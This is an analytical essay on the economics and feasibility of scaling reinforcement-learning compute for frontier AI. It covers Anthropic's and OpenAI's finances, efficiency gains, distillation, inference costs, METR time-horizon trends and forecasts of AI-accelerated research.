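Anthropic's financial position is clearer than OpenAI's because it published detailed accounts before listing its shares in November 2026. Its revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second and $16.8 billion in the third, according to *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026). By the end of October, its revenue was running at about $81 billion a year (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026).

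Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. The listing brought in about $81 billion more. The cash on hand and the listing proceeds would together cover the rental cost of the thousandfold run at 2031 prices and 30% utilisation, but Anthropic needs the money for other things.

Anthropic lost far less on its operations in the third quarter of 2026 than its net loss suggests. Its operating loss, which includes computing costs, was $567 million, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's revenue surged 1,127% year over year in Q3 2026* (2026). Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*, reports a net loss of $23.3 billion and attributes it largely to computing costs. Mowshowitz explains an earlier loss of about $80 billion as an accounting effect: Anthropic's rising share price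 increased the recorded value of notes that investors could convert into shares. The same effect probably accounts for most of the third-quarter net loss.

Anthropic's spending commitments are a more serious risk. By November it had $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, with $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030. That averages a little over $100 billion a year for all of its research and customers. Even if Anthropic used half of each year's amount for research and a tenth of that half for one final run, the run would have a budget of about $5 billion.

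OpenAI had committed about $750 billion by September, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. In 2025, it had an operating loss of $20.92 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion, according to leaked accounts described in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, put its annual revenue rate at over $40 billion in August 2026, three times the rate a year earlier. The combined rate for OpenAI and Anthropic had risen from $30 billion to $105 billion in less than eight months.

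You and Bye point out that if revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the world economy in about six years, so such growth would soon have to end or transform the economy. They do not predict this, but they also see no clear sign of when growth will slow. The growth may have come mostly from coding agents becoming useful, in which case it could fade as the market fills up, or further improvements may open new markets.

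Anthropic's growth has slowed since the spring. Its annualized revenue was about $65 billion at the end of July and rose 25% over the next three months. At that pace, revenue would still grow 2.4-fold in a year.

Small changes in growth matter because Anthropic has to order compute years before it knows how much it can sell. Its finance chief, Krishna Rao, warned that slightly different monthly growth rates lead to very different results within a year or two (24/7 Wall St., 2026). Revenue of $81 billion would grow to about $260 billion after two years at 5% a month, but to more than $510 billion at 8%. A company that buys enough chips for the higher figure but earns the lower one could go bankrupt. Anthropic's customers mostly pay for what they use and can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026), but the company still has to pay for the chips.

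### How much revenue the run would need

A simple budget shows how much revenue a developer would need to pay for the run out of its normal business. Suppose it spends half of its revenue on compute, as Anthropic did in the second quarter of 2026, and half of that compute goes to research. This is close to OpenAI's division in 2025, when research took about $9 billion out of some $16 billion of reported spending on cloud computing. If the final run then takes 10% of research compute, the revenue needed is

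cost of the run / (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1) = 40 × cost of the run.

If the final run takes half of research compute, the multiple falls to eight. The table applies both multiples to runs at 30% utilisation, assuming that each year RL compute grows fourfold and price-performance improves 1.4-fold.

| Size of the run, compared with today's | Date | Rental cost | Annual revenue needed if the run takes 10% of research compute | If it takes 50% |
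|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | Late 2026 | $0.9 billion | $37 billion | $7 billion |
| 10 | Mid-2028 | $5.3 billion | $210 billion | $42 billion |
| 100 | Early 2030 | $30 billion | $1.2 trillion | $240 billion |
| 1,000 | Late 2031 | $170 billion | $6.9 trillion | $1.4 trillion |

At 10% utilisation, every dollar figure would triple. The table leaves out pre-training, which would add noticeably to the cost of the smallest run but very little to that of the largest. Developers can exceed the budget as long as investors cover the difference. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, which would roughly match or exceed its revenue.

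A tenfold increase looks affordable for either company. Anthropic could afford a hundredfold increase if its revenue tripled and it gave half of its research compute to the run. The last factor of ten is much harder to afford. Anthropic's revenue would have to grow about 76% a year for five years to reach $1.4 trillion a year by late 2031. To reach $6.9 trillion, it would have to grow 2.4-fold every year, which is the pace of late 2026.

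The world's largest companies have annual revenues in the hundreds of billions of dollars. One person who replied to Nesov's essay estimated that a product mildly useful to everyone, like those of today's technology giants, brings in around $100 billion a year. AI companies could earn trillions only by doing a good part of the work people are now paid to do, a market worth tens of trillions a year. The thousandfold run is therefore affordable mainly if AI has already taken over a large amount of paid work.

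A developer that could afford the run might still lose money on it. If half of the extra revenue from a better model went to running the model, a $170 billion run would need to bring in $340 billion in extra revenue to break even. If experiments cost as much as the run, the developer would need $680 billion. It would also have to earn this before a competitor caught up, and a company that copied its methods could spend much less on experiments.

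### Paying for it in steps

Epoch AI expects investors to pay for one tenfold increase at a time, which would let them base each decision on the revenue from the last system. One of Nesov's critics thought that revenue was a better guide than estimates of the eventual market's size, which are mostly guesswork.

Anthropic's contracts already work partly this way. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments either depend on suppliers obtaining money, buildings or permits, or include a right to cancel. Anthropic expects to spend only $4.3 billion of this by September 2027. Its agreements with SpaceX, which would cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, allow either side to withdraw with 90 days' notice from early 2027. These terms let Anthropic cut spending if revenue falls short, but they also mean it cannot be sure of getting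 the chips if revenue keeps growing.

Developers can also spread the cost by having suppliers and lenders pay for the equipment. Anthropic's listing documents include up to $42 billion of financing from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. In June 2026, a group including Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone sought about $35 billion to provide Anthropic with more than a gigawatt of computing, according to Tech Times' *Anthropic AI Safety Warning Meets $35B Compute Deal* (2026). Forkast reports $71 billion of such private loans for Anthropic within two months, backed by Broadcom's credit.

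This kind of borrowing spreads the risk as well as the cost. Some of the lenders are also suppliers, investors and customers of the same developer, so a fall in demand for AI would hurt them all at once. Forkast estimates that Nvidia has $600 billion of exposure to computing it has helped finance for OpenAI. If OpenAI could not pay, Nvidia would lose both the money and one of its largest buyers.

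Opinions differ on how close the limit is. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson (2026) concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate constraint, and Anthropic's November listing supports this. But in *The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips*, Hoffman (2026) reported in October that lenders were becoming noticeably more fearful and exasperated.

Smaller suppliers are already having trouble. Patience reports that Anthropic may cancel a $34.9 billion contract with Lambda, a cloud company that missed a lease deadline, and that up to $44.6 billion of computing from another, Nscale, depends on financing that Nscale has not found. Unsecured bonds from CoreWeave, one of the largest such companies, yield around 15%, which shows investors see a substantial risk of default. Nvidia has said it will now support these companies only once they have their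 own financing and working capacity. The leading developers can still raise money, but some of the companies that build their data centres can no longer borrow cheaply.

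## Efficiency gains, better base models and longer thinking as substitutes

A developer that cannot afford to multiply its RL compute by a thousand may be able to get much of the same improvement by making its training more efficient, starting from a better pre-trained model or letting the finished model think for longer. Developers already do all three, and each costs far less than the thousandfold increase.

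### Effective compute

Effective compute is raw compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If a new method reaches the same score with a third of the FLOP, a developer that adopts it triples its effective compute without adding chips.

Suppose that the raw compute of the largest RL run triples every year, as the world's stock of AI chips did in 2025, and that efficiency triples every year too. Effective compute then grows ninefold a year, and a thousandfold increase takes

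log(1,000) / log(3 × 3) ≈ 3.1 years,

compared with 6.3 years from hardware alone. The run of early 2030 would use about 32 times as much raw compute as today's, or 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP. At 30% utilisation, it would need 6 million H100-equivalents for 100 days instead of 190 million. Renting them at $2 an hour would cost $29 billion instead of $930 billion.

### How fast training becomes more efficient

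Most estimates of efficiency concern pre-training. Researchers usually pick a test score and measure how quickly the compute needed to reach it falls. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three similar estimates. Epoch AI found that the compute needed halves every eight months, a 2.8-fold efficiency gain per year. Amodei guessed fourfold, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated about threefold from the falling prices of open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

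The rate of efficiency gains may be higher if post-training is included. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. Efficiency alone would take ten years to provide a thousandfold increase at the low end of that range, and less than two years at the high end. Developers publish too little about post-training compute for outsiders to calculate a separate trend for RL.

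The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, gives a higher estimate. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds that the training compute needed to match an existing level of ability fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. But this rate is for developers who are catching up and can learn from the leader's methods and outputs. A developer doing a run a thousand times larger would be trying to pass the best existing model, so its efficiency would probably improve more slowly.

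Controlled experiments give lower rates. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports on small models trained with the published methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per model. The newest data alone reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and the newest methods alone by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduced it about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year, which is less than the 44-fold total that multiplying the two separate gains would suggest.

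The table combines several of these rates with the growth rates for raw compute discussed earlier.

| Yearly growth in raw compute | Years to 1,000 times more effective compute, with no efficiency gains | With 1.57-fold gains a year | With 3-fold gains | With 10-fold gains |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.4-fold | 20.5 | 8.8 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| 2.5-fold | 7.5 | 5.1 | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| 3-fold | 6.3 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
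| 4-fold | 5.0 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 1.9 |

Efficiency matters most when hardware grows slowly. If spending stops rising and only better chips add compute, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency shortens the wait for a thousandfold increase from 20 years to less than five.

These rates may not apply to RL, where the equivalent of better text is better tasks. Epoch AI attributes much of the progress in RL since o1 to better tasks, but no published experiment separates their effect from that of better algorithms, such as the recipe with more than twice the slope of DeepSeek's. Many of the improvements Khatri and colleagues tested only brought a model to its ceiling sooner, so a model already close to its ceiling would gain almost nothing from them, however much they increased effective compute.

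### Distillation

The largest measured savings come from distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a stronger teacher model. In its simplest form, the student trains on text the teacher generates. In on-policy distillation, the student generates its own answer, and the teacher calculates probabilities for the possible next tokens at each point in it. The student then adjusts its probabilities towards the teacher's. This gives it feedback on every token, whereas ordinary RL may give it one score for the whole answer.

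The Chinese company Alibaba trained its smaller Qwen3 models with one method and then the other, according to its *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that on-policy distillation brought a Qwen3 model to 74.4% on the 2024 AIME in 1,800 chip-hours, while RL took 17,920 chip-hours to reach 67.6%. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), distillation raised a model with 1.7 billion parameters from 10% to more than 41% on the same exam in 150 updates. RL brought the model to about 25% in 150 updates and 35% in 240.

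Other researchers have made distillation even more efficient. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* that most of what the student learns comes from the beginning of each answer. They stopped each answer early and matched the results of full distillation with 2 to 47 times less compute. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) combined distillation with RL. The student learned its teacher's more concise reasoning, so its rollouts became shorter and each training step soon took less time than in ordinary RL, even with the extra work of running the teacher.

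None of these savings account for the compute used to train the teacher. Alibaba could distil its small models with little compute because it had already trained large ones. A student can sometimes outperform its teacher. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, a model with 0.6 billion parameters did so on logic puzzles, but its teacher had already been trained with RL on the same kind of puzzle. Distillation is therefore a good substitute for RL in every model except the most capable one. It also changes the economics of a very large run, because both the developer and competitors that train on the model's outputs can transfer the results to cheaper models.

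### Gains that depend on scale

Some of the measured progress in efficiency may result from growing compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that pre-training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations from small models, one at a time and then together, and found that all of them combined made training less than 10 times more efficient.

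They then compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM at several sizes. The transformer's efficiency advantage grew with compute, from 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to the scale of notable models in 2023 gives a total gain of 3,360-fold from all innovations. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text account for 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale.

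If this is right, efficiency gains depend partly on the compute growth they are supposed to replace. A developer whose compute stopped growing would miss the extra benefit that existing methods provide at larger scales. It would also find it harder to discover new methods of this kind, because they show little benefit in small experiments. But Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the trend from LSTM runs of less than 10¹⁷ FLOP to about 100,000 times as much compute, and they did not study RL.

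The effect on year-to-year estimates could be modest. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and calculates that last year's methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match it, a 3.3-fold gain. It then tries the new methods with last year's compute, 10²⁵ FLOP, and finds that the old methods would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵, a 2.5-fold gain without any growth in compute. At 2.5-fold a year, a thousandfold gain from efficiency alone would take seven and a half years, compared with just under six at 3.3-fold. Davidson expects the difference to be small in practice because he thinks companies compare new methods with recent ones, over a period when compute has grown only a few times.

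Benchmark scores can overstate efficiency too. Developers can tune a model to the kinds of questions that tests contain, and distilled models tend to do better on tests than on unfamiliar work. Epoch AI reduces its estimate only slightly for this, because models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks. Epoch also notes that models improved over the previous year although training compute hardly grew, which is hard to explain if efficiency depends mainly on scale. But RL's share of training compute rose over roughly the same period, so more RL compute may have produced part of that improvement.

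### A return to larger pre-training runs

RL had to provide so much of the progress in 2025 partly because pre-training had stalled. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* says that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o, and that it has since fixed its problems with pre-training. Transformer attributes the pause to a shortage of chips and to the cheaper gains then available from RL. OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and a pre-training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have occupied around half of them for three months.

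The compute saved by scaling pre-training instead of RL depends on the rate at which one can substitute for the other. If half of GPT-6 Astra's compute went to pre-training, multiplying that half by ten would take 4.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP and raise the total to 5.5 times Astra's. At Ord's rate, this would improve the model as much as a thousandfold increase in RL compute, but the RL increase would raise the total to about 500 times Astra's. If the RL slope is twice as steep as Ord's rate implies, pre-training would have to grow a hundredfold to match, raising the total to about 50 times Astra's. If RL scales as well as pre-training, pre-training would also have to grow a thousandfold, which would save no compute.

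So the more pessimistic someone is about RL, the more attractive pre-training should look. The tenfold increase would need about 1.8 million H100-equivalents for 100 days at 30% utilisation, roughly half of what OpenAI probably had in mid-2026. Text may be a tighter limit than chips. If the developer divides the increase equally between a larger model and more data, it needs about 3.2 times as many tokens. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast, much of the past gain came from selecting the best parts of a fixed stock of web pages, which cannot continue forever. Synthetic text might extend the stock, but the podcast's experiment did not test how well that works. Models may also learn little from text about long tasks in which an agent has to notice and correct its own mistakes.

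A stronger base model also makes RL more productive, as Shen and colleagues found in chess. One likely reason is that stronger models succeed often enough to learn from their attempts. Suppose a model attempts each of a set of hard tasks 16 times. If 1% of its attempts succeed, it has at least one success to learn from on 15% of the tasks. If a better base model raises the success rate to 10%, that share rises to 81%, more than five times as many tasks. If the better model also needs half as many tokens per attempt, it gets 11 times as many tasks with a success from the same number of tokens. If it has three times as many parameters, and so uses three times as many FLOP per token, it still gets almost four times as many such tasks per FLOP.

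### What GPT-6 Astra's results suggest

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra can solve problems in fewer written steps than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for Sol. On a test of writing software exploits, Astra succeeded 42.4% of the time, compared with 30.3% for Sol, and produced substantially fewer tokens.

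*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* goes further by making the model answer without any written reasoning. Astra scored 89% on GPQA Diamond, up from 64% for GPT-5.5, and 92% on ARC-AGI-1, up from 28%. The researchers estimate that, under this restriction, Astra can do half of the tasks that take a person 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5.

That estimate is rough because Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 tests. To make up for the lack of harder tests, the researchers added 10 imaginary ones with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail them all. On the real tests that were hard enough to give a usable result, the median was only two to three minutes.

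Much of the improvement probably came from pre-training. Epoch AI observes that models have rapidly become better at reasoning without written steps. It says that RL does not seem to be the cause and that the trend may require larger models. But OpenAI changed Astra's pre-training, RL and alignment training together and has not published the effect of each. RL can also teach a model to be brief. The gains were uneven too. On Artificial Analysis's index, which combines many tests, Astra scored 61.2 and Sol 60.9.

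### Longer thinking instead of more training

Ord bases his claim that RL helps mainly by making longer reasoning useful on a comparison of two models. One is Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, and the other is an October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5, which he assumes Anthropic used to build it. He estimated how well Sonnet 3.7 would score if it wrote no more than Sonnet 3.5, based on how its score rose with the number of tokens. He credited the improvement at that length to RL and the rest to longer reasoning.

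| Test | Gain at equal length (points) | Further gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MATH level 5 (competition problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Practice AIME problems | 4 | 45 | 92% |

If further RL works in the same way, only users who pay for still longer answers would get the full benefit of the thousandfold run. But the comparison covers just one pair of models from one company, early in the growth of RL. Astra's shorter solutions also suggest that newer models do not always need more tokens to do better.

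Extra inference can still replace extra RL when a model can solve a task but does so unreliably. At Ord's rate, the thousandfold run, which would cost about $170 billion to rent in 2031, helps about as much as using 30 times as much inference. A developer that spent $6 billion a year on inference would pay about $170 billion more to give every answer 30 times as much thinking for a year, so above that level of spending the RL run would be cheaper. But few questions warrant that much thinking. If those questions accounted for a tenth of inference spending, the developer would have to spend $60 billion a year on inference before the RL run became cheaper.

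Developers can also use more inference by generating many answers and choosing the best. Ord's estimates mostly leave this method out, and Epoch AI suggests that it could make inference an even better substitute than he thinks. The method works best where a program can recognise a correct answer, as in mathematics and coding.

### The falling price of a given ability

Epoch AI disagrees with Ord mainly about how long the extra cost of inference lasts. In February 2026 it estimated that the price of reaching a given level of ability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. Its example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Because each token cost more, the total price fell only about threefold, which is equivalent to fivefold over a full year.

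A larger study in September found a faster decline. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell 47% every quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In less than 18 months from January 2025, the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond fell from 30 cents per question to 0.04 cents.

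At this rate, thinking 30 times longer would cost as much in about 16 months as the shorter thinking costs today. If prices fell fivefold a year, this would take about two years. The thousandfold run is likely to become possible only much later. Cheaper inference also makes rollouts cheaper.

The decline may be slower for the abilities that matter here. Roodman and Bye found that the price of reaching a given test score falls 66% a quarter when the score is new but only 32% a quarter two years later, perhaps because companies charge a premium until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early fall comes from shrinking profits rather than better technology. A commenter on the article added that AI companies sell at a loss, which also lowers prices. Another expected the cost of finished work to fall more slowly than the cost of test scores, because the cost of finished work includes failed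 attempts and the time people spend checking results. Epoch AI thinks that models below some size may never become good general agents, however well developers distil them.

Both arguments leave out what a developer most needs to know before paying for a thousandfold run. Epoch AI's prices are for scores that some model has already reached, so they don't measure the cost of reaching a higher score for the first time. Ord's comparison doesn't establish whether ten times more RL makes each token more useful or mainly makes the model write more of them. A developer could test this second question by giving two copies of the same base model different amounts of RL and comparing them at many lengths of reasoning. The leading companies could easily run this experiment, but none has published one at frontier scale.

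## Whether slower compute growth would slow capability gains

Slower growth in compute would probably slow AI progress eventually, because developers need chips to test new methods as well as to train models. But the effect might take years to appear, and AI systems that speed up research could offset much of it. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) make the most explicit case for a slowdown in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, where they derive a formula linking growth in compute to growth in the length of tasks that AI agents can complete.

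### Time horizons

The formula predicts a model's time horizon. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes. From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon doubled roughly every seven months.

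METR pays professionals to complete software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records their times. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. The 80% horizon is shorter because it requires greater reliability.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, which agents usually finish several times faster. The agent's even chance of success is an average across such tasks, and its chance on any one of them may be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results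 on the rest. METR's tasks have clear goals and need little background knowledge, so horizons for ordinary work are probably shorter.

### From compute to horizons

Whitfill and colleagues assume that a model's horizon, Y, depends only on its effective compute, C × A, where C is training compute and A is the efficiency of its training methods. They make a second assumption about how methods improve:

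growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β.

E is the compute a developer uses for experiments. λ measures how much research speeds up when the developer runs more experiments, and β measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as methods improve.

If experiments grow faster than ideas get harder to find, A speeds up, and in the opposite case it slows down. It settles at a steady rate when the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which happens when

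growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E.

The horizon's growth rate is the growth rate of C plus that of A, multiplied by γ, the percentage by which the horizon rises for each 1% increase in effective compute. If training and experiments each take a constant share of research compute, both grow at the same rate as the total. Then

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of research compute.

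Horizons and compute both grew at steady rates until 2025. Whitfill and colleagues conclude that γ stayed constant and halving compute growth would therefore halve horizon growth. These growth rates are logarithmic, so a fall from fourfold to twofold growth a year counts as halving.

The formula uses an estimated γ of about 0.45 and a λ/β of about 0.95 taken from earlier work on OpenAI. With these values, it gives a horizon that doubles about every seven months if research compute quadruples every year, and every 14 months if research compute only doubles every year.

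Whitfill and colleagues checked whether γ is constant by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. The models in each family share nearly the same training methods, so differences in their horizons come mainly from compute. A single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation in horizons over four orders of magnitude of compute, or 95% after adjusting for how well each model balanced its size against its training data. But the largest models did slightly worse than a straight line predicts. Whitfill and colleagues also estimated most of these horizons from ordinary benchmarks instead of measuring them directly.

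### The projected delays

Whitfill and colleagues turned the formula into a forecast using OpenAI's projections of its compute spending. In those projections, growth continues at about its historical rate until 2028 and then slows. The forecast is that models will reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend had continued. They will reach that horizon at 80% reliability seven years later than the trend implies.

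Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after compute growth has slowed. Suppose that the horizon doubles every seven months for 28 months, then every 14 months. A milestone four doublings away still arrives on time, but one eight doublings away takes 84 months instead of 56.

The delays could be even longer. When Whitfill and colleagues let γ fall as compute grows, which results for the largest models suggest may happen, the delay in reaching a 50% horizon of one week rose from two years to seven. Adding human researchers to the model made little difference. If their number keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, as at OpenAI, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

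### What METR has measured since

Time horizons have grown faster than the trend of doubling every seven months. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, down from 185 in 2024. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives 129 days for models since 2023, with a confidence interval of 104 to 158.

Horizons that double every 129 days grow about sevenfold a year. In the data that Whitfill and colleagues used, OpenAI's compute and horizons grew at nearly the same rate, so under their model, compute would also have to grow about sevenfold a year. But OpenAI's total compute grew only about fourfold a year from 2023 to 2025. The switch to RL may explain some of the difference, since it brought large gains for very little compute. In the model, those gains would count as better methods, but they came faster than growth in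 experiments alone would predict.

A slowdown would also matter less on the faster trend. A horizon of one working month (about 167 hours) is just over six doublings beyond that of GPT-5, released in August 2025. At seven months per doubling, models would reach it in early 2029, but at 129 days per doubling they would reach it in late 2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins.

The slowdown has not started, so no measurement can test it yet. METR's tasks are also becoming too easy. When METR revised its task collection in January 2026, it acknowledged that few of the tasks were beyond the latest models. In May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. If the model's true horizon was about 16 hours, horizons had grown sevenfold in the nine months since METR published GPT-5's result, compared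 with the 2.4-fold growth predicted by the seven-month doubling trend.

### How much of the growth comes from RL compute

Whitfill and colleagues model all research compute, and RL training runs are only part of that. Combining their value for γ with the exchange rates between RL and pre-training gives an estimate of what a thousandfold increase in RL compute would add by itself.

| A thousandfold increase in RL has the same effect as | Growth in the time horizon | Time to achieve the same growth at the recent pace | Share of recent horizon growth, if the increase takes five years |
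|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 times more pre-training (Ord's rate) | 2.8-fold | 6 months | 11% |
| 100 times more pre-training | 8-fold | 13 months | 21% |
| 1,000 times more pre-training | 23-fold | 19 months | 32% |

By this estimate, if RL compute stopped growing, horizons would grow between a tenth and a third more slowly than they have recently. The calculation probably understates the slowdown. Its value for γ comes from models that had little or no RL, while RL seems to help most with the long tasks that determine a horizon. It also assumes that experiments and other training continue to grow. A shortage of chips or money would limit those too, so it would slow horizon growth much more than a decision to stop scaling RL.

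### Why the effect might come late

Even a general slowdown in compute growth would not stop progress immediately. Developers need time to turn new chips into better methods and finished models, so data centres that open in 2027 and 2028 could keep producing gains for some time afterwards. But the lag may be short. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that while compute is growing quickly, research adjusts within months to a change in that growth.

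A fixed stock of chips can still run new experiments every day. In the equation, training efficiency keeps improving when E stops growing, but its growth rate falls as ideas get harder to find. If β is 1 and efficiency was tripling every year when the number of chips stopped growing, it would still rise about 2.1-fold in the first year and 6.5-fold over five years, compared with 243-fold over five years at the old rate.

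The most important argument that capability gains would not slow is that AI may be making researchers so much more productive that they need less growth in compute.

### How much AI has sped up research at Anthropic

METR investigated this at Anthropic from August to October 2026. Its staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on training compute, benchmarks, headcount and the use of AI. METR warns at the start of *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

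METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The published estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

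METR's rough guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

If METR is right, individual researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) works through the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Suppose better methods and more training compute had each supplied one unit of progress a year. Doubling total progress means going from two units a year to four. If training compute still supplies one, methods must supply three, which means improving three times as fast. If methods had originally supplied two-thirds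 of progress, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so tripling their output of new methods takes more than three times as much labour. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress in methods rises with the square root of labour, and tripling it requires nine times as much labour. Cotra considers progress two to three times faster, which requires four to nine times as much labour. She raises the estimate to about ten times because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

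Cotra's figure depends heavily on the assumed weights. In a July 2026 METR note, a researcher guessed that overall progress would double when researchers became about 3.5 times as productive. Earlier that year, Greenblatt estimated in *My picture of the present in AI* that making engineers 1.6 times as fast sped up progress by only 15 to 20%, because engineering is one part of research.

### Forecasts after METR's report

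The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario about rapid AI progress, sharply shortened its forecasts because of METR's findings. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. At that point, a company would do better with automated researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI.

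They interpret METR's estimates to mean that AI now speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is consistent with attributing 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 to AI. In their most aggressive forecast from less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 was below 4%.

Lifland and colleagues estimated the date in several ways. Extending recent gains in "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run, gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's data on how many research tasks it has automated gives late 2027, and extending its employees' own estimates of their speed-up gives mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues' full model, restricted to cases that match the 1.7-fold speed-up, has a median of February 2027. It gives later dates if it must also match a smaller, 1.2-fold speed-up in May.

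The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all start from data on Anthropic and most depend on either METR's estimate or Anthropic's own reports about automation. Lifland and colleagues also say they do not yet know why their earlier model was wrong. Their forecast is a reasonable reading of the recent trend, but errors in a few shared inputs would move nearly all the dates together.

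Compute still matters in their approach, which measures progress in effective compute. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) said in February that they expected slower growth in training compute and the number of human researchers to slow progress, before counting any help from AI. The November forecast puts the automation of research in 2027, which is too early for it to be prevented by OpenAI's projected slowdown from 2028 or the funding shortage Nesov expects around 2029.

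Whitfill and colleagues exclude this possibility by assuming, in their main model, that research depends on experiments alone, so extra labour from AI has no effect. They say the model would no longer apply if AI research could sustain its own acceleration without more hardware. The two forecasts therefore differ mainly on whether better researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments.

### Can research continue with few new chips?

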